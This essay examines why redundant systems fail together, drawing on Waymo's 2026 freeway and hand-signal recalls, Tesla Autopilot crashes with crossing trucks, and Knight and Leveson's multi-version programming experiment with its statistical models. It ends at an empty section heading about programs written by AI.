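The first 13 entries come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. A month later in the Bay Area, cars drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

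The June remedy addressed both. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a zone. Despite these different layers of protection, cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives counts of eight and three incidents from the November recall documents. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the stated aim of the 6 November update, to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes." Three days later, three cars entered lanes that construction crews had marked with cones. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

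California's Department of Motor Vehicles based its ban on two events. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. They were probably among the eight in Waymo's count, since the dates and descriptions match. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The police were conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it.

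The department called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" to public safety. In a statement to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026), it stressed that the new incidents had followed restrictions and corrective actions taken after 18 May. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. The company described the episodes as largely isolated and continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

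Of the 13 entries in the June report, five happened on one day and seven on another. If 13 independent events had fallen at random over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, the chance that at least seven would fall on the same day is about one in two million. The events were clearly connected by the software, and probably also by the place, because many cars can pass one construction site in a night. A badly marked closure could confuse several human drivers too. Waymo did not report how many other cars, driverless or human-driven, passed the same closures correctly, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the clustering was due to the software.

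### Police hand signals

The second November recall, which followed a collision, concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6 November, two weeks before it filed the recall. When it filed the closed-lane recall, it was still working on a remedy.

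An officer's signal remains in force when a lorry passes between the officer and the car. If the traffic light behind the officer is green, a car that acts only on current sensor data has a clear instruction to go. The right response depends on retaining what the sensors detected earlier, as it did in Tempe. Waymo has not disclosed whether its software failed to retain the signal or failed in some other way. Extra sensors would help little here, because the lorry blocks both cameras and lidar, and radar cannot recognise a gesture.

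### Why the vehicle counts differ

The number of cars in each document depends on the date and on which cars the document covers.

| Document | Cars | Which cars |
|---|---|---|
| Towed-truck recall, February 2024 | 444 | Fifth-generation system, software from before 20 December 2023 |
| School-bus investigation, October 2025 | 2,000 | NHTSA's estimate of the fifth-generation fleet |
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth generation, with the faulty release |
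| Flooded-road recall, May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth generations |
| Construction-zone recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth generation, able to drive on freeways without a driver |
| School-bus query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Cars covered by NHTSA's query |
| Closed-lane and hand-signal recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generations |

The two November recalls cover the same 4,488 cars, apparently the whole driverless fleet, so adding the figures would count each car twice. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions an early report that put the number at 3,871. The reporter probably took that figure from the June recall, which has the same number. The query covers 172 fewer cars than the school-bus recall it examines, perhaps because Waymo had retired some of them.

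The number of cars recalled grew mostly because Waymo's fleet grew, not because the defect was wider. Waymo's May 2025 recall covered 1,212 cars, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25-E034* (2025). Each recall total includes every car that had the software, whether or not the car ever encountered the scene that made the software fail.

### What the cars did, and why

The record of what the cars did is fairly reliable. It comes from Waymo's own reports and, in some cases, from video or statements by public agencies. The causes are less certain. Waymo left the cause field empty or marked it "not reported" in its filings on the towed truck, the school buses and the June construction zones, although it explained part of each failure elsewhere in the same documents.

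| Case | Waymo's account | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Towed truck | Wrong prediction of the pickup's motion | Which path the software predicted, and whether it recognised that the pickup was on tow |
| School buses | After a change in prediction, clearing the way took priority over staying stopped | How many later passings had another cause |
| Phoenix ramps | The cars did not recognise the closure signs | Whether the software missed the signs or misunderstood them |
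| Bay Area cones | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both | How many of the seven entries had each cause |
| Hand signals | Something blocked the officer from view | Whether the software forgot the signal |

The school-bus case is the best understood. The cars had already begun to yield to the bus, so detection was not the problem. The ramp closures are harder to interpret. The detector might have missed the sign, or it might have read the sign correctly while the planner failed to connect it with the ramp ahead. In either case the car would drive past the sign, so an outside observer couldn't tell which failure had occurred.

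None of Waymo's explanations involves a broken sensor. In each car, the signals from every sensor went to software with the same gap. Adding a fourth type of sensor would not have corrected the software's mistaken conclusion that the car had to move for a school bus with its stop arm out.

### Fixing rare cases one kind at a time

Koopman's test for a heavy tail is whether the same failures keep recurring or new ones keep appearing. Waymo's recalls contain both.

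Besides the towed truck, the school buses, the closed lanes and the hand signals, the scenes that were new to Waymo's cars included floodwater, which led to a recall in May 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that an empty car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit on 20 April. NHTSA (2026) describes the defect as software that may let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. Slowing is a sensible first response to an uncertain hazard, but the car also needed to stop.

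Recalls can accumulate without the cars getting worse, because more driving exposes them to more rare scenes. Waymo's cars had driven about 10 million miles without a driver when it issued the towed-truck recall, and have now driven more than 200 million. A kind of scene that occurs on average once in 50 million miles had an 18 percent chance of appearing in the first 10 million, and would be expected about four times in 200 million. Driving on freeways also exposed the cars to scenes that don't occur on city streets.

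The recurring failures are more troubling, because finding a failure was supposed to be harder than fixing it. They recur partly because a category such as "closed lane" contains many different scenes. A sign at a ramp, a row of cones and a line of patrol cars all close a road, but they look very different. Software that has learned to recognise two of them may miss the third. The June remedy may have worked well on the scenes from April and May but covered only part of the category.

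Another reason is that rules interact. Moving aside for a bus and steering away from a hazard on a freeway are usually helpful, but both became dangerous when they outweighed a more important rule. If a car has 20 such rules, there are 190 pairs that could conflict, and each additional rule adds at least 20 more. The school-bus failure appeared when a new prediction method made the car apply its rule about priority vehicles in the wrong place, although the rule itself had not changed. Engineers therefore have to retest old scenes after each update, including scenes with no known connection to the part they changed.

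None of the later recalls described here concerns a towed vehicle, which is mild evidence that the towed-truck fix worked. If Waymo's cars met such a truck once in 10 million miles, they would have met about 19 more since the first. But the real frequency is unknown, and a harmless contact might not lead to another recall. This fits the view that a narrow, well-understood failure can be fixed permanently, while a broad category of failures takes repeated attempts.

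In the meantime, Waymo can keep its cars away from scenes they handle badly, as it did with freeways in April, May and November. This works immediately, even if engineers do not understand the failure, but it also removes the service. The company must know in advance where the difficult scenes will be, which is easier for freeways than for towed trucks.

### A good average and a shared weakness

Waymo answers criticism of these incidents by citing its strong overall crash record. Potter reports the company's claim that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injury. In Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo claims twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or about 92 percent fewer.

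These comparisons divide the number of crashes by the miles driven, then compare the result with an estimate for human drivers in the same cities, which is difficult to make. Many minor human crashes are never reported to the police, while a driverless fleet records nearly every contact, so a simple count would make the fleet look worse than it is. Counting only crashes with injuries reduces this problem. The human estimate also has to cover a similar mix of roads, because crashes per mile differ between freeways and city streets. Waymo calculates these figures itself and has an interest in favorable results, but the reductions are so large that moderate errors in the estimate would not reverse them.

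Deaths are too rare to support an equally firm conclusion. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Over 200 million miles, a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would average 2.4 deaths, with a 9 percent chance of none. The evidence is also weaker for freeways, since Waymo opened freeway trips to riders only in 2025 and has probably driven most of its miles on ordinary streets.

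Waymo's cars can have a low crash rate and still fail repeatedly on particular scenes, because they can be much better than people at ordinary driving and worse in some uncommon situations. People often crash because they are drunk, tired, distracted or going too fast. Waymo's cars are never drunk or tired, so they avoid a large share of ordinary crashes. However, a sober, attentive person would rarely drive between cones into a construction zone.

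Uncommon failures barely change the average crash rate. Suppose human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, or 800 in 200 million miles. With 82 percent fewer, Waymo's cars would have 144. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 24 times in 2026, without a collision. If each of those 24 entries had injured someone, the total would have been 168, still 79 percent fewer than human drivers.

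An average also doesn't show how failures are distributed. If 50 human drivers pass each closed lane and each has an independent 2 percent chance of entering it by mistake, one car enters each closure on average, and the chance that ten or more enter the same one is less than one in 10 million. If the 50 cars instead belong to a fleet whose software handles 49 out of 50 closures correctly but fails at the fiftieth in every car, the average is still one car per closure, but all 50 cars enter the same one and endanger the workers there.

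Waymo's fleet lies somewhere between these extremes, because its cars arrive at different moments and in different traffic. The company can also withdraw every car from a road after the first mistake, which no group of human drivers can do. The benefit depends on how quickly it reacts. Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May, and Waymo didn't restrict freeway driving until the next day.

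## Florida, 2016: a crossing truck that camera and radar both failed to stop for

In Waymo's recalls, signals from every sensor went to software with the same gap. Two types of sensor can also fail to identify the same object as an obstacle for different reasons, which may have happened in Florida on 7 May 2016. Joshua Brown, aged 40, was travelling east on US Highway 27A near Williston in a Tesla Model S when an oncoming truck turned left across his side of the road. The car hit the trailer at 74 miles an hour and went underneath it. The impact tore off the roof and killed Brown.

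Brown was using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steered within the lane and controlled the speed, but he was responsible for watching the road and braking. Although the car was not driverless, the crash is relevant to redundancy because the car had both a camera and a radar, and its automatic braking depended on how the software combined their data. A driverless car also has to combine data from its sensors, and it has no driver to brake if the system misses an obstacle.

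### Ten seconds on a straight road

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes a clear day, a dry road and a straight approach. From the top of a slight rise, Brown and the truck driver could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. With firm braking, a car going 74 miles an hour stops in about 80 metres, a distance it covers in 2.4 seconds at full speed. Brown neither braked nor steered. His last recorded action, almost two minutes before the crash, was to raise the cruising speed to 74.

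Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed to the crash, because the system let Brown stop paying attention for long periods and use it on a road with crossing traffic, against the advice in Tesla's manual.

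The car also had a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both were switched on, and neither activated.

### What the braking system could respond to

Automatic emergency braking was then designed to prevent rear-end collisions. NHTSA's report on its investigation, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), explains how this affected both sensors. The camera used a Mobileye chip, whose software had learned to classify vehicles from a large set of images of their rear ends. The side of a trailer was not a target in that set. Tesla's radar system was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, but the truck was crossing its path.

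Camera and radar work on different physical principles, but in this system both served the same narrow purpose. That gave them a shared cause of failure that using different types of sensor could not remove.

None of the dozen carmakers NHTSA asked reported a system up to the 2016 model year that could brake for crossing traffic. In NHTSA's track tests, a Tesla and a Mercedes avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a vehicle crossing ahead. Earlier research for the agency had found that crossing vehicles come into view so late that the software often recognises them too late or not at all. According to the same research, braking for them could increase false alarms.

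Tesla's car had one function that might have helped. Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system* quotes the company as saying that, since January 2016, Autopilot could brake for anything that interrupted the road surface ahead if the radar signal was consistent with it. This is a form of detecting any solid object, and the camera did not need to recognise the side of a truck. The NTSB confirms that the car could brake for an object it could not classify, but only if both the camera and the radar detected it.

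### The bright sky and the overhead sign

Tesla gave a separate explanation for each sensor. In a blog post reprinted by WRAL TechWire, it said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky." Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in a tweet quoted by SiliconANGLE that the radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign" to avoid braking unnecessarily.

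The company was less certain in private. According to *Tesla looking at cameras, radar in Florida crash* (2016), it told Senate staff in late July that its engineers had two main theories. Either both sensors had failed to detect the truck, or the camera had missed it and the computer had judged the radar signal to be false. The difference matters for redundancy because in the second case the radar had worked, but the software discarded its signal.

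| Point | Did the NTSB confirm it? |
|---|---|
| The car did not brake or warn the driver | Yes |
| An unclassified object had to be detected by both sensors | Yes |
| The system was not designed to identify crossing trucks | Yes |
| The camera could not distinguish the trailer from the sky | No |
| The software took the radar signal for an overhead sign | No |

The NTSB did not reject Tesla's last two points, but it had little evidence to test them against. The images investigators recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event. The car's data contained no record of a detection, but a radar signal that the software dismissed might not have left one. The investigators also depended on Tesla to extract and interpret the data.

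The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem, which rules out a camera blinded by the sun. Tesla's explanation is still possible, because a white trailer in full sunlight can be about as bright as the sky behind it.

### Why radar software ignores still objects

Radar measures how fast an object is getting closer. If a car is travelling at 70 miles an hour and an object approaches at 70, the object is standing still. Most still objects that a radar detects are harmless, such as signs, bridges and guard rails. Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) gives the example of a discarded drink can, which reflects radio waves so strongly when its hollow end faces the car that it can look like a large obstacle.

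An overhead sign is especially difficult because a conventional car radar measures height poorly. Suppose a sign is 5 metres higher than the radar and the middle of a trailer's side is 2 metres higher. At a distance of 150 metres, the sign is 1.9 degrees above the horizontal and the trailer is 0.8 degrees above it. A 2 percent change in the road's slope shifts the angle by as much as this 1.1-degree difference. Tesla notes that a sign beyond a rise, or a bridge over a dip, often seems to be on a collision course until the car is too close to brake.

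Engineers therefore often make the software give little weight to stationary objects unless there is other evidence of danger. A car that braked for every object ahead would have endless false alarms, Koopman told Carrier Management.

A crossing truck is moving, but it can look still to a radar, which measures only the part of its speed that lies along the line of sight. If a truck crosses at a right angle with speed v, and its direction from the car is θ degrees away from straight ahead, that part is

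v × sin θ.

If a truck is crossing at 11 miles an hour, 3 degrees from straight ahead, only 0.6 miles an hour of its speed is along the radar's line of sight. The radar could still detect the truck's sideways movement by tracking its direction from the car over time, but a radar with poor angular resolution does this badly.

A trailer also resembles a sign in shape, since both are large metal surfaces with open space underneath. The radar can therefore mistake a trailer for a sign, while the camera can fail to distinguish it from the sky. If Tesla's account is right, the two sensors had unrelated weaknesses, and a high white trailer across the road happened to expose both.

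### "Either" and "both"

With two sensors, engineers have to decide what the car does when only one detects a hazard. It can brake if either sensor detects something, or only if both do. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of hazards that the sensors miss, and f₁ and f₂ the shares of ordinary scenes in which they raise a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the rates for the whole system are:

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
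|---|---|---|
| Either | m₁ × m₂ | f₁ + f₂ − f₁ × f₂ |
| Both | m₁ + m₂ − m₁ × m₂ | f₁ × f₂ |

Suppose the camera misses 4 percent of hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of ordinary scenes, while the radar misses 10 percent and raises a false alarm in 1 percent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any realistic values.

| | Misses in 1,000 hazards | False alarms in 1 million ordinary scenes |
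|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 40 | 1,000 |
| Radar alone | 100 | 10,000 |
| Brake if either detects | 4 | 10,990 |
| Brake only if both detect | 136 | 10 |

Requiring both sensors to detect a hazard almost eliminates false alarms, because a shadow that sets off the camera rarely coincides with a drink can that sets off the radar. But the system now misses a hazard whenever either sensor does, so the car misses more hazards than it would with either sensor alone.

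Correlated errors make the "either" rule miss more hazards and the "both" rule miss fewer. If the radar missed half of the 40 hazards that the camera missed, instead of a tenth, the "either" rule would miss 20 hazards instead of 4. The "both" rule would miss 120 instead of 136, because more of the misses would overlap. It could never miss fewer than 100, because the radar misses that many. Making the sensors more diverse, the usual remedy for correlated errors, therefore does not help the "both" rule catch more hazards.

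The "both" rule is easier to defend in a driver-assistance car than in a driverless one, as long as the driver is watching. An attentive driver can brake for a hazard that the system misses, but has little time to cancel hard braking that the system starts by mistake. Uber made a similar choice when it suppressed its test car's braking and relied on the operator.

The "either" rule would not necessarily have saved Brown. If the camera detected nothing and the radar software had already classed the trailer as a sign, neither sensor would have triggered braking. For the car to brake, the software would also have had to treat sign-like signals as possible obstacles, which would have raised the radar's false-alarm rate. Under the "either" rule, nearly all of those extra alarms would have made the car brake.

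In September 2016, four months after the crash, Tesla announced a way to avoid some crashes like it. At first, its cars would record the positions of still objects that the radar detected, without braking for them. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add its location to a list of things to ignore, which would not include a truck across the road. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, a car would brake gently on radar evidence alone, and would brake fully when the estimated probability of a collision reached about 99.99 percent. Fortune (2016) reported that Musk was confident the radar would detect "anything metallic or dense" and make the car brake.

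NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) provides later evidence on false alarms, covering about 695,000 Teslas from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Drivers using cruise control or Autopilot complained that their cars suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 miles an hour on an empty road, often in sunshine with shadows on the surface. Some of this behaviour coincided with Tesla's still-disputed switch in mid-2021 from combining radar and camera to using cameras alone. Arithmetically, a car should have more false alarms if it no longer needs a second sensor to confirm a detection, but the timing does not prove that this was the cause. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case. Drivers typically cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator, which passengers in a driverless taxi cannot do.

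### Delray Beach, 2019

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a truck crossing US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida. The car was going 69 miles an hour with Autopilot on. It passed under the trailer, which tore off the roof, and the 50-year-old driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) reports that neither the car nor the driver braked, and that the car gave no collision warning.

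The crash happened at 6:17 a.m., 27 minutes before sunrise, so the sky behind the trailer was not brightly lit. The car was also a newer model with eight cameras, three of them facing forward. The bright sky may have contributed to the Williston crash, but this kind of failure could happen without it.

The Delray Beach crash also provides better evidence about the "both" rule. Tesla told the NTSB that automatic emergency braking still required the radar and the camera to agree. The camera software had not consistently detected and tracked the truck, and no camera detection had matched the radar data. "Not consistently" suggests that the camera software detected the truck at least some of the time. The report does not say what the radar detected, so an "either" rule might or might not have made the car brake. Under the "both" rule, occasional detections by one sensor could not have made it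 brake.

Tesla also said the system was not designed for crossing traffic or for preventing crashes at high speed. A system that was would have had little time to react. The truck was crossing at about 11 miles an hour, and the car hit it roughly 13 metres behind its front end, so the truck had been in the car's lane for about 2.6 seconds. The car covered 80 metres in that time and needed about 68 metres to stop under firm braking, which left 0.4 seconds to detect the truck and decide to brake. To gain more time, the software would have had to react before the truck entered the lane, but then it would also have reacted to some trucks that were about to stop at the side of the road.

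The crash happened in conditions Tesla had not designed Autopilot for. The surrounding 5 miles of highway had 34 side roads and driveways. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers prevent drivers from using such systems on unsuitable roads. The other five described what they planned to do, but Tesla did not formally reply. During another investigation, it told the NTSB that such limits do not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it.

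That position makes the driver the only backup when the sensors disagree. At Delray Beach, the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds before the crash. At 69 miles an hour, it would have first warned the driver to hold the wheel after about 25 seconds without detecting hands.

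## Knight and Leveson, 1986: 27 independently written programs fail together

Multi-version programming, also called N-version programming, is meant to keep a system working when one of its parts is wrong, unlike Tesla's braking system, which worked only if both sensors were right. Several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. A computer then runs every version on each input and acts on the majority answer.

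The benefit depends on how often the versions fail together. If each of three versions fails with probability p, and their failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is

3p² − 2p³.

If each version fails once in 1,000 times, the vote would go wrong only about three times in a million. Some supporters concluded that voting would allow each version to be less reliable than a single program would have to be.

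Engineers were already relying on this idea by the mid-1980s. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its wing flaps. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. Such a comparison misses an error that both programs make. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported an experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently.

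### One specification and a million tests

Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program receives up to 100 points that represent radar echoes, checks 15 conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. One condition is whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius.

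The students could consult reference books but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program so the screening would not remove the same errors from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust. Each program produced 241 true-or-false results per test, and a single wrong result counted as a failure.

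Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests, and even the worst was right on 99 percent. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed.

| Programs that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

### How many joint failures chance would produce

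Independent programs also fail together now and then. If programs i and j fail on fᵢ and fⱼ of a million tests, chance alone should make them fail together on about

fᵢ × fⱼ / 1,000,000

tests. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. By chance they should have failed together on 0.3 tests. They actually did so on 323, which means that program 20 failed every time program 8 did.

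Adding up this figure for all 351 pairs gives the total for the whole experiment. The worst program failed 9,656 times and the other 26 failed 9,306 times between them, so the pairs that include the worst program contribute 9,656 × 9,306 / 1,000,000 = 89.9. The other pairs contribute 37.8, for a total of 127.7. This total counts a test three times if three programs fail on it, once for each pair, and correcting for that brings it to about 127 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives the same figure, and the test statistic that Knight and Leveson published implies about 126.

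The observed number was ten times as high, about 100 standard deviations above the number expected if the programs failed independently. On the same assumption, three or more programs should have failed together on less than one of the million tests, but they did so on 704.

### Shared mistakes and shared difficulties

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but all the programs used a comparison function that ignores very small differences. Angles of 1 and 1.1 degrees differ by 10 percent, while their cosines differ by only 0.003 percent, so the function can treat two different angles as equal. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but Knight and Leveson report that it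 made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times.

More than one programmer also made a mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two may lie in opposite directions, 180 degrees apart, or in the same direction, zero degrees apart. These programmers remembered only one of the two cases. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and whenever the second failed, the first did too.

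Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found apparently different logical errors that caused correlated failures, because some inputs are difficult in several parts of the problem. Checking that two programs share no faults therefore does not show that they will fail independently.

### Why independent work does not give independent failures

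Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why this might happen. They imagined the whole population of programs that programmers might write for one specification. Let q(x) be the share of those programs that fail on input x, which measures how difficult the input is. If two teams work independently, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is q(x)². Averaged over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, the chance of a joint failure is

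E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q).

The first term, the square of the average failure rate, is the product rule's prediction. The second, the variance of q, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise. In any realistic problem some inputs are harder than others, so programs fail together more often than the product rule predicts, even if the teams never communicated.

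Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if the results were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one land tails is evidence that the second condition applies. Similarly, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard. The argument does not depend on who writes the programs or how. Researchers have measured correlated errors in neural networks too.

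Shared failures can greatly increase the number of programs a voting system needs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, which uses invented difficulties, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs and the voting system must fail no more than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but 17 are needed under Eckhardt and Lee's model.

Adding more programs to a vote makes it less reliable on inputs that most of the programs fail on. If 60 percent of programs fail on an input, a majority vote among three chosen at random fails 65 percent of the time, and a vote among five fails 68 percent. A car whose networks voted on what an object was would have the same problem with any object that most of them misclassified.

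### Two driving systems and 10 million scenes

Suppose a car has two perception systems and brakes if either detects a hazard. For simplicity, every scene contains a hazard. One scene in 1,000 is unusual. Each system misses the hazard in half of the unusual scenes and in one of every 100,000 ordinary scenes. The numbers are invented, but they show how wrong the product rule can be.

| | Scenes | Missed by the first system | Missed by both |
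|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Ordinary | 9,990,000 | 100 | 0.001 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 5,100 | 2,500 |

Each system misses 5,100 hazards in 10 million scenes, or 0.051 percent. An engineer who knew only this average and applied the product rule would expect 0.00051² × 10,000,000 = 2.6 joint misses. The model gives about 2,500, nearly a thousand times as many. The second system misses 49 percent of the hazards that the first one misses, compared with 0.051 percent of all hazards.

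Making both systems ten times better in ordinary scenes would leave the 2,500 joint misses almost unchanged. Adding a third system of the same quality would only halve them, to 1,250. If both systems instead missed a quarter of the unusual scenes rather than half, joint misses would fall to 625. Most driving consists of ordinary scenes, so a developer can collect a lot of evidence about the miss rate in those scenes, even though it has little effect on joint misses.

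The figure of 2,500 is also optimistic, because it is based on the assumptions that all unusual scenes are equally difficult and that the two systems miss them independently. If both systems learned from the same data and missed exactly the same unusual scenes, they would both miss 5,000 of them, and the second system would catch none of the first one's misses there.

### Deliberately different methods

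The Eckhardt and Lee model assumes that both teams find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If the teams use different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty function, and the chance of a joint failure becomes

E[q_A × q_B] = E[q_A] × E[q_B] + Cov(q_A, q_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. In theory, then, two programs could fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

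For the two driving systems, suppose that half of the unusual scenes involve glare and half involve objects that barely reflect radio waves. A camera system misses 90 percent of the hazards in the first half and 10 percent in the second, and a radar system does the reverse. Each still misses half of the unusual scenes, but both miss the same 900 instead of the same 2,500. Despite this improvement, they still fail together about 350 times as often as the product rule predicts, because both systems miss a much larger share of either kind of unusual scene than of ordinary ones. To match the product rule, each system would have to miss no more than about 5 in 10,000 of the scenes the other misses.

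Using different sensor types is one way to make methods different, but it does not guarantee a low covariance. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that it reduces shared physical sensor failures, but the software processing the signals may still have correlated design faults. Tesla's camera and radar in Florida had this problem because neither system was designed to respond to a crossing truck. A different method can also be too unreliable to be worth adding. If method B is much worse than A on average, a program made with A and one made with B may fail together more often than two made with A.

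Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, applies the same reasoning to hardware components whose chance of failure varies with their environment. For example, fog degrades both cameras and lidar, so multiplying their average failure rates underestimates how often they fail together.

### Students, small programs and other objections

The sharpest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent multi-version programming, and from several of his former students. Avizienis argued that the results reflected a "casual programming process" and that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered the objections one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

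The programmers were students, but so were those in the UCLA experiments. One participant had more than ten years of professional experience and still made mistakes that coincided with those of a student with none. Similar teaching doesn't explain the result either, because all the correlated failures involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson agreed that professionals might produce somewhat different results, but saw no obvious reason why their programs would fail together less often.

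The programs were also small by industrial standards, at 327 to 1,004 lines, as was the comparable UCLA program, at 1,288 lines. Knight and Leveson argued that few companies could afford to write a whole large system several times, and that most would duplicate only its most critical functions, which may be about the size of these programs. They conceded that their experiment could not examine the connections between components, where many faults in large systems arise.

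Critics also considered 200 acceptance tests too few, but the students had already tested their own programs. The average failure rate was 0.07 percent, far lower than the 27 percent in an earlier UCLA experiment, although the UCLA inputs may have been harder. More testing might not have helped much, since a separate study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. People who write tests may overlook the same special cases as people who write programs.

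The result held up elsewhere, which is the best answer to the critics. In a NASA project, students at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to the one Avizienis recommended. The researchers, who included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Better methods may well reduce correlated failures, but by Eckhardt and Lee's argument, they could eliminate such failures only by making every input equally difficult.

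### Several versions can still beat one

Knight and Leveson concluded only that the reliability of multi-version programming might be lower than the independence formula predicts, not that the method was useless. Their data also contain evidence in its favour. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated how often every possible group of three programs would have failed under majority vote. The average single program failed on 698 tests in a million, and the average group of three on 37, which is 19 times better. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about one test in a million.

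Much of the improvement came from outvoting the worst program. With that program excluded, the average single program failed 354 times and the average group of three failed 32 times, an 11-fold improvement. Some groups of three did worse than some single programs, and no group could have done better than the six programs that never failed. But a developer does not know in advance which program will be best, and voting protects against choosing a bad one.

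Researchers disagree about whether the added protection is worth the expense of writing several versions. The software researcher Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three ordinary versions would usually be more reliable than one program given all the effort, and that the advantage would grow as programs improved. Littlewood and his colleagues found support for this in Knight and Leveson's data but not in NASA's. In the six conditions NASA tested, having programs vote in threes reduced the failure rate by factors of 2 to 64, and the improvement was smallest where the individual programs were most reliable. If NASA's pattern held for driving software, a backup would add less protection as the main system improved, because the remaining failures would be concentrated in scenes that are hard for both.

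### Programs written by AI

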